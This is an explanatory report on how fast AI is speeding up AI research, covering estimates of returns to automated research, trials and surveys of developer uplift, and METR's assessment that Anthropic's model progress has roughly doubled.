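Forethought's estimate starts from Epoch AI's work on image recognition. Epoch compared growth in the training efficiency of these systems between 2012 and 2022 with growth in the number of researchers in the field, and found that r was about 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5. Forethought raised the figure to a range of 1 to 4 because researchers also make models more capable and find ways to get more out of a trained model. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing.

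A few months later, Davidson and Houlden set out such adjustments one by one.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

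Only the first figure in this table comes from measuring a field's progress against its researchers. The rest depend on judgement, and some of the adjustments are large enough to reverse the answer. The final figure would be about 0.6 without the doubling for more capable models, and about 2.1 without the correction for larger hardware. Davidson and Houlden therefore give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60 per cent.

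Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used newer data and also got a borderline result. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power each one uses, so Tadepalli starts from how fast the compute needed to run a model with a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates based on training and gets an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an estimate for r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. Staff numbers leave out the help that researchers already get from AI. If that help is growing, research effort has grown faster than staff numbers and r is lower.

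Other recent figures make an explosion look more likely. Tadepalli cites Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, all above 1.

Tadepalli also objects to the simple growth equation because it implies that enough mediocre AI researchers can replace a brilliant one. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for each other, and AI can do only some of them. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI both learns new tasks and becomes more efficient fast enough. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

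The range of tasks seems to be growing fast enough. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023 the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software and works out how much research work each doubling would automate. The resulting return for capability, which also has to exceed 1, is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. But the calculation assumes that research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests.

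Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing which measurements would help most. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

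### The first jump

The value of r describes what happens after AI has taken over research, but the takeover would itself speed up progress. Davidson and Houlden estimate this initial speed-up separately. They imagine an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, giving it 900 times as much labour. In their model, the faster thinking makes software progress 5.5 times faster. The larger number of researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, for a total of about 15, because they duplicate each other's work.

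They compare this with what AI researchers expect. Five researchers considered the same scenario. Their answers imply a tenfold jump in software progress when they were asked about the total, but a 28-fold jump when they were asked about each source of the speed-up separately. In another set of interviews, researchers thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow them down by 40 per cent, which implies about a 21-fold jump.

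Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They reason that weaker AI will already have made many of the easy improvements by the time full automation arrives. These figures are for software progress only. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so with no new chips, an eightfold speed-up in software would make overall progress four times faster. A tenfold overall speed-up would require software progress to be 20 times faster, which is towards the top of their range.

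### Fixed chips and physical limits

The historical estimates of r come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, and the extra compute may have produced some of the software progress. The dispute over whether labour can replace compute therefore matters here too. Each increase in scale may also have opened up easy improvements that were not available before. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would run out of these improvements. Davidson and Houlden cut r from 3 to 1.7 for this reason, based on two measurements of image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months.

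Forethought replies that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. They may also be able to learn from smaller experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But more efficient software helps much less if experiments have to grow with the models.

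Training a new model can also take months, which might stop the loop from speeding up. Forethought responds that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, they could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to make it better. Davidson and Houlden added shorter training runs to their simulations, and the results barely changed.

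In practice the stock of chips would probably keep growing. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers two other loops, in which AI designs better chips and helps to manufacture more of them. It gives a probability of about 50 per cent that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are informed guesses, though historical returns to hardware research look high. Forethought's 2025 report cites estimates that the cost of computing has halved five to seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. But the hardware loops depend on physical manufacturing, so they would probably take effect more slowly.

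A more basic problem is that r must eventually fall to zero, because physical hardware limits what software can do. No software could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate that after full automation, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10,000 times as many computations as a human brain performs in 30 years, which should leave room for at least a 10,000-fold improvement. The rest of their estimate is a guess about how far better data and learning methods could surpass the brain. The largest historical gain they mention is a hundredfold improvement in three years.

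These limits could matter long before software reaches them. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has gone through only a sixth of the doublings between it and its limits. When all the inputs are at their median values, the pace of progress peaks only about 17 per cent above the level set by the first jump. In this central case, nearly all the speed-up comes from the jump rather than the feedback loop. The loop would add much more only if r started well above 1.2.

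Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 per cent chance that AI will make more than three years of progress within one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it will make more than ten. Ten years of progress in one year would be a tenfold speed-up sustained for that year. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

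### Why 13 per cent might be enough

AI could also speed up its own development through the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI does some of the work in every sector, including research. This raises output, and people can invest part of the extra income in more chips and research. Better chips and software then make AI labour cheaper. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

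In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough to bring on explosive growth. Automating 8 per cent would double the economy's growth rate. These results depend on the share of national income that goes to workers and on how quickly ideas get harder to find in each technology, which they take partly from Bloom's work. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

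The 13 per cent figure is the point at which growth starts to feed on itself, so it is compatible with Amdahl's law, which describes a single speed-up of a fixed job. Under that law, doing 13 per cent of a job instantly makes the whole job only 1.15 times faster, and AI must handle at least 90 per cent of the job to make it ten times faster. The growth may still be slow at first, and Davidson and colleagues say an economy close to the threshold could take many decades to explode.

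They also assume that production follows a Cobb–Douglas function, so adding AI labour to the automated tasks can raise output without limit, even if people do no more of the other tasks. Under Amdahl's law, output would have a limit. Even under Cobb–Douglas, though, the gains from adding AI labour are small when AI does few of the tasks. If AI labour had an exponent of 0.13, for example, a tenfold rise in output would require about 50 million times as much AI labour. An economy that kept reinvesting its gains might eventually reach that point, but a single advance in AI would not be enough.

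The Cobb–Douglas assumption is the main reason to doubt the 13 per cent figure. If tasks are poor substitutes for each other, the ones that only people can do become bottlenecks. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that each additional AI worker would then add less, so the growth from AI would trail off. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, but show that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, a condition close to Tadepalli's second. In an economy with strong bottlenecks, growth would therefore not become explosive if AI took over 13 per cent of tasks and then stopped. The paper leaves these bottlenecks out of its most dramatic scenario, in which AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, and output goes to infinity within six years.

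### Tenfold gains without an explosion

Research could become ten times faster without runaway growth. Suppose software has been doubling every three months, and AI makes that progress ten times faster on the day it takes over. If r is 0.7, λ is 1 and the company gets no new chips, progress slows to its old pace after about eight months. By then the company has made almost two years' worth of software progress at the old pace.

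A tenfold gain could also last if the number of chips keeps growing. Research effort then grows both because there are more chips and because the software uses each chip better. If r is below 1, software progress eventually settles at a steady rate, which is 1/(1 − r) times what it would be if effort grew only as fast as the number of chips.

| r | Long-run software progress compared with no feedback loop |
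|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times faster |
| 0.7 | 3.3 times faster |
| 0.8 | 5 times faster |
| 0.9 | 10 times faster |

So if r were 0.9, feedback could make software progress ten times faster for as long as the chips kept multiplying and software stayed far from its limits, but it would not cause an explosion.

On the other hand, r could be slightly above 1 without making much practical difference. If r were 1.05, with Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.3 in place of λ, each doubling of software would take only 1 per cent less time than the one before. Software would have to double about 70 times before progress became twice as fast, and by their estimates it would reach its physical limits first.

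## What trials and surveys show about individual researchers

All of these calculations depend on how much AI already speeds up researchers. Published estimates for early 2026 alone range from about 1.5 to 13 times. Most come from METR or Anthropic, and they cover programmers and AI researchers far better than other scientists.

### Trials with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure uplift is to decide at random when people may use AI. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source software developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly allowed AI on some and forbade it on the rest. METR found that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20 per cent.

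The tools in that trial are long out of date, so it is poor evidence about today's models. The slowdown may not have been typical even in 2025. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if results varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, similar trials could have found anything from tasks taking 55 per cent less time to tasks taking nearly three times as long. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed remains more relevant than the slowdown, because many other estimates of uplift rely on people's impressions.

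METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. This time the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast, and the new ones took 4 per cent less, making them about 1.04 times as fast. Both results are compatible with AI having no effect.

METR doesn't trust these figures much. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led to more refusals. Of the developers who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

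Leaving a few such tasks out of a trial can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. In total, AI reduces 65 hours of work to about 45, a speed-up of 1.4 times. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured speed-up is only 1.04 times.

Many developers also found it hard to report how long each task had taken, because they now used agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) and turned to something unrelated while the agent worked. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than measured, although the bias has some limit because most developers and tasks stayed in the study.

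This problem gets worse as AI improves. As people gain more from AI, fewer of them will agree to work without it, so trials that depend on their agreement will understate the gain by more.

### Comparing two models on one task

METR's pilot of November 2026 avoided the problem by letting everyone use AI. METR asked all the participants to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which gives the speed-up of 1.8.

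Because METR set the task, participants could not withhold the jobs that suited AI best or inflate the result with extra work of little value. But this was only one task, and its clear numerical score made it the kind of work that current models do especially well. The total uplift also depends on how much Opus 4.6 already helped. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast.

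*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes measuring uplift, or how much AI speeds up work, with a standard set of tasks, each with an estimate of how long a person would need without AI. Writing a basic interpreter for the programming language JavaScript, for example, might take 80 hours. Engineers would then do the tasks with each new model. With 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI, a round of testing would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in AI research. This is cheap, but nobody would do the tasks without AI to check the estimates, so any error in them would carry over into the measured uplift.

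### Transcripts of people at work

People who refuse to work without AI can still be studied through records of their work with it. In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026), Amy Deng of METR studied 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven METR technical staff using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Deng estimated how long each person had worked by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. A language model then read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results by hand. Depending on the person, the estimated time by hand was about 1.5 to 13 times the time they had spent.

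Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift. The transcripts cover only the work that people gave to Claude Code, expecting it to help. Some of that work would not have happened without AI. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, this was true of three and a half, which made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time to do all eight by hand.

The language model also tended to overestimate. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates Deng compared them with, but more often too high than too low. This is partly because people specialise, so they do their own tasks faster than an engineer with only general experience would. When Deng asked several colleagues how much faster Claude Code had made their day's tasks, all of them gave lower figures than those estimated from the transcripts.

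The person with the highest factor ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly used one at a time. Deng thinks this may partly explain the higher factor. If so, METR's trials may have missed a source of uplift, because they had developers do one task at a time. But the extra tasks a person takes on to keep several agents busy may be worth less.

### A survey of technical workers

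METR also asked about other dates in the survey of 349 technical workers that put the median gain at 1.4 to 2 times in value and threefold in speed. The median respondent thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. The March 2025 estimate covers the period of METR's first trial, when developers who thought AI made them faster were in fact slower with it. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimate may be right, but memory is weak evidence of how much AI helped them.

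METR looked in detail at the seven people who answered tenfold or more to at least two of the questions about value, and it doubted most of their claims. Two had made work public that METR could examine, and it is confident that both overstated the change. It doubted two more because their descriptions of what their agents could do seemed implausible. A fifth seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that this person had gained more in quantity than in value. It could not judge the remaining two.

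METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may do different work, or they may overcorrect for METR's earlier finding that people overestimate their gains. METR leans weakly towards a third explanation, that knowing about this finding made the staff's answers more accurate.

Respondents also said they would give up a median of 29 per cent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. This is consistent with AI having greatly increased what they produce, but METR considers it weak support because the question was hypothetical and employers receive much of the benefit when staff become more productive.

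The sample is another weakness. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and heavier users of AI reported larger gains. If enthusiasts were also more likely to reply, the medians are too high. The second trial had the opposite bias, because it lost the enthusiasts.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has asked its own staff about uplift several times, and their answers have risen steeply.

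| Models in use | Date | Who answered | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Fewer than 20 staff | Median 2 times, mean over 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 staff | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 |
| Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 130 research staff | Median 4 times |
| Internal models | Autumn 2026 | Staff, informally | About 12 times |

Even if all of these answers are too high, their growth could be informative, as long as people exaggerate by about the same factor each time. But the groups differed in size and in how Anthropic chose them; the estimates for Opus 4.5, for instance, came from heavy users. Wunan drew attention to these estimates in a post on the forum LessWrong and quoted the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected they were inflated.

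In the March poll, staff compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower than four, because many respondents may not have considered possible biases or exactly what the question meant. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

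Greenblatt did not believe the fourfold figure. In his April piece for Redwood Research, he guessed that the serial labour acceleration from Mythos Preview was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He thought that Anthropic employees who had thought about it carefully would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. He wanted the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and he preferred to hear from staff who understand the different measures of uplift rather than from a representative sample. Anthropic later described its method in more detail.

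Anthropic's chief executive had also been more cautious than the staff. In a podcast interview in February, Amodei put the "total factor speed up" from coding models at 15 to 20 per cent, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier. If he meant the company's overall progress, this implies a labour acceleration of about 1.5 times under Greenblatt's rule, whereas the median employee in the survey of 16 estimated twofold.

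By November, however, Greenblatt's estimate looked low. Under his rule, a labour acceleration of 1.55 times speeds up overall progress by only 1.2 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected no more than 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If AI were the only cause, labour would have to have accelerated more than fivefold under the same rule. Better models since April may explain part of the difference.

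Cotra uses the doubling to argue that the recent reports of twelvefold uplift are roughly right. Giving labour and experiment compute equal weight, Cotra estimates that labour had to speed up four to nine times to produce the doubling, and perhaps ten times to maintain the new pace as ideas get harder to find. Cotra calls this very uncertain. The calculation infers the labour speedup from the company's pace, so it is not independent evidence about individual researchers. METR saw more direct evidence at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative.

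In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project also warn that the staff's figures may be too high, although they extrapolate those figures in one of their forecasts.

Staff surveys can also produce answers that are too low. In the survey of 16 people, Anthropic also asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic used the answers to argue that the model was not close to automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Anthropic also told staff at the start of the questionnaire that it would use the results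 to help rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, which METR thought could have encouraged reassuring answers.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher probability, and Anthropic asked them what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these exchanges, but worried that people might find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting that person as a no.

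Records of what people produce do not depend on their impressions. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, a rise that better hiring cannot explain. The company also produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. But nobody assigned the tools at random, and people may adopt a tool when they have work that suits it. Counts of code and contracts also don't measure quality. The same is true of the eightfold rise in code from which Kwa inferred an uplift of more than two.

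By August, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The employees can't keep up with what the agents produce, so the extra hours don't make them seven times as productive. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read all of the agents' output.

### Tests of the models themselves

Anthropic also tests its models on research tasks. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

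The figure of 52 measures how fast a program runs, not the uplift to the researcher who asked for it. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code left, and that real training runs would not speed up nearly as much. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other and with people. It shows that Claude now surpasses skilled people at one well-defined part of research, but it does not measure how much of a researcher's week that part takes up.

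Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic searched real sessions from early 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and found 129. It showed Claude models the work up to each moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

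Researchers were bound to do badly in this comparison because Anthropic had picked moments when they had made a poor choice. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and there the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Even if half of all research decisions were poor, a model that won 64 per cent of the time on those and 20 per cent on the rest would beat the researcher on only about 42 per cent of all decisions. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still evidence that the models improved, since they all faced the same moments.

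In a third experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results by how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

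### Why estimates from the same months disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the figures measure different things. If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks with AI, and AI makes those tasks four times faster, those 20 hours produce what would have taken 80 hours without AI.

| What the estimate includes | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Only the tasks done with AI | 4 times |
| The whole week, including meetings and other work without AI | 2.5 times |
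| The whole week, with little credit for work that only AI made worth doing | 1.7 times |

The last row assumes that 47 per cent of the 80 hours is work the researcher would not otherwise have done, as in Deng's small sample, and that this work is worth a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, which is within the range Kwa suggested for such work. A researcher could therefore honestly report a fourfold gain when an outsider who knew all the facts would put it at 1.7 times.

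Work that people would not have done by hand can still be valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, reducing one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is very unlikely to have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were valuable but probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

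Anthropic's March poll tried to exclude this extra work by asking only about projects staff would have worked on anyway. But people can add low-value tasks to those projects too. METR suspects that Anthropic's survey respondents think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which overstates their gain.

Careful wording doesn't fully solve the problem. METR asked its 349 workers how long they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of that value they would have produced without it. The two answers should have been equivalent, since a person who would need twice as long would produce half as much, but they differed noticeably. METR now recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity, because they may judge the gains more accurately than the workers do.

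Some of the disagreement is probably real. Anthropic's staff use models that the public can't yet buy, and people with the same model use it very differently, as Deng's seven colleagues did.

METR's first trial gives some idea of how wrong self-reports can be. The developers thought AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had added 19 per cent, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by the same factor would reduce Anthropic's fourfold estimate to 2.7 and the twelvefold one to 8. But METR knows of no other study that has compared people's estimates with their measured speed, and the error may have grown or shrunk since 2025. By May 2026 one Anthropic employee had not written code by hand for about five months, and people in that position have little recent work without AI to compare with.

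## How fast AI companies are now improving their models

Another way to measure AI's effect on AI research is to look at companies' models instead of their researchers. If AI has sped up the research, a company's models should be improving faster than they used to. Checking this requires placing models from different years on the same scale.

### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark cannot provide that scale, because models soon outgrow it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, therefore combines many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on each one follows an S-shaped curve:

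score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone, choosing the values that fit them best overall. Two models can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

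If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and models that are one, two, three and four points more capable score 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. These steps all count as equal progress on the index, although the first adds 23 percentage points to the score and the last adds only 3. Near the top of a benchmark, a few badly written questions can therefore hide a one-point gain in capability or make it look as if there was one.

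The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI originally gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and, after changing the scale, gave it 150. So a model with 150 points is not 50% better than one with 100. Comparing rates of improvement is safer. If a company used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30, its rate has doubled, and changing the zero or the size of a point would not alter that ratio. But the ratio does depend on the S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well while stretching the top of the scale and squeezing the bottom, which would change the ratio. An index can therefore rank models much more reliably than it can show whether progress has sped up.

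The scores are also noisy. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 134.3 points, with a range of 129.9 to 138.7. Leading models were gaining roughly 17 points a year at the time, so the range covers about six months of progress. It takes several models to show that a trend has changed, and analysts can disagree about the shape of the change. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by comparing several kinds of curve, including a straight line, two lines with a break between them, and curves that steepen steadily.

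Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change, so progress can speed up because of a better training method, without AI having done any of the research.

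### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes models it has not released. METR used the AECI in the assessment it published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

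METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated each one by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. The dates therefore reflect when each model could start helping with research.

In METR's main analysis, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

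The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from other assumptions METR tried, such as different distributions of task difficulty. According to Brinsa, METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The scores alone are therefore consistent with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If so, including their models distorts the comparison, and 1.9 is the better figure. The published evidence does not show which is right.

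Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much.

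Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a document published in August, it said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. These figures all come from Anthropic's data, so they add less support than an independent measurement would.

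### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. The most obvious alternative explanation is faster growth in training compute, but METR is confident that this did not happen. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

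In the interviews, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas, which is one way AI might have sped up the work. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it, as *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out.

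METR understands that AI cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" there, which suggest that it might soon. So far, most of the gain seems to come from AI helping people. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

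Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and METR could state where Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR said Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The material METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

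The AECI result is therefore the part of the case that METR was allowed to publish, so outsiders can examine the 1.9 figure and the assumptions behind it. But METR's confidence rests on more than that result, and outsiders have to take the 80 per cent figure largely on trust because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration.

METR's record gives some grounds for that trust. It published the 1.4 figure and the disagreement within its team, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

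### Other readings of the steeper line

The steeper trend doesn't seem to come from a single unusually good model, because the unreleased models kept improving at the faster pace. Mythos Preview scored far above the models before it, and Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Adding the latest unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

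But the jump and the steeper slope could both be real. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope afterwards, and found that the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the model, raised this to 1.69. dprkay suspects progress ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached double the old pace. There are too few models, and the error bars are too wide, to tell whether this version or METR's is right.

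After METR published its results, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had a year earlier. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no sign of it. Anthropic's trend steepened later, also by a factor of about two. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the leading models are not improving at four times the original rate.

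This is a serious alternative because it fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is also compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a better training method can get more out of the same compute. If it is correct, AI's help with research has barely affected the pace. METR judges instead that AI is now the main cause, but its evidence is mostly redacted. A second acceleration at OpenAI would be better evidence for METR's judgement, because OpenAI has already had its gain from reasoning training.

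### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra reached the figure of perhaps tenfold labour by working backwards from METR's result in three steps.

Cotra first separates better algorithms from larger training runs. Anthropic sometimes calls better algorithms "compute multipliers", because they have the same effect as multiplying the compute. Suppose the two together used to equal three doublings of compute a year, one from larger runs and two from algorithms. Twice that pace is six doublings a year. Larger runs still supply only one, so algorithms have to supply five, 2.5 times as many as before. If the two had originally contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

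Next, Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights on labour and experiment compute, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour.

That would be enough only at first, because improvements get harder to find. Cotra allows for several months of this growing difficulty and arrives at the present figure of ten.

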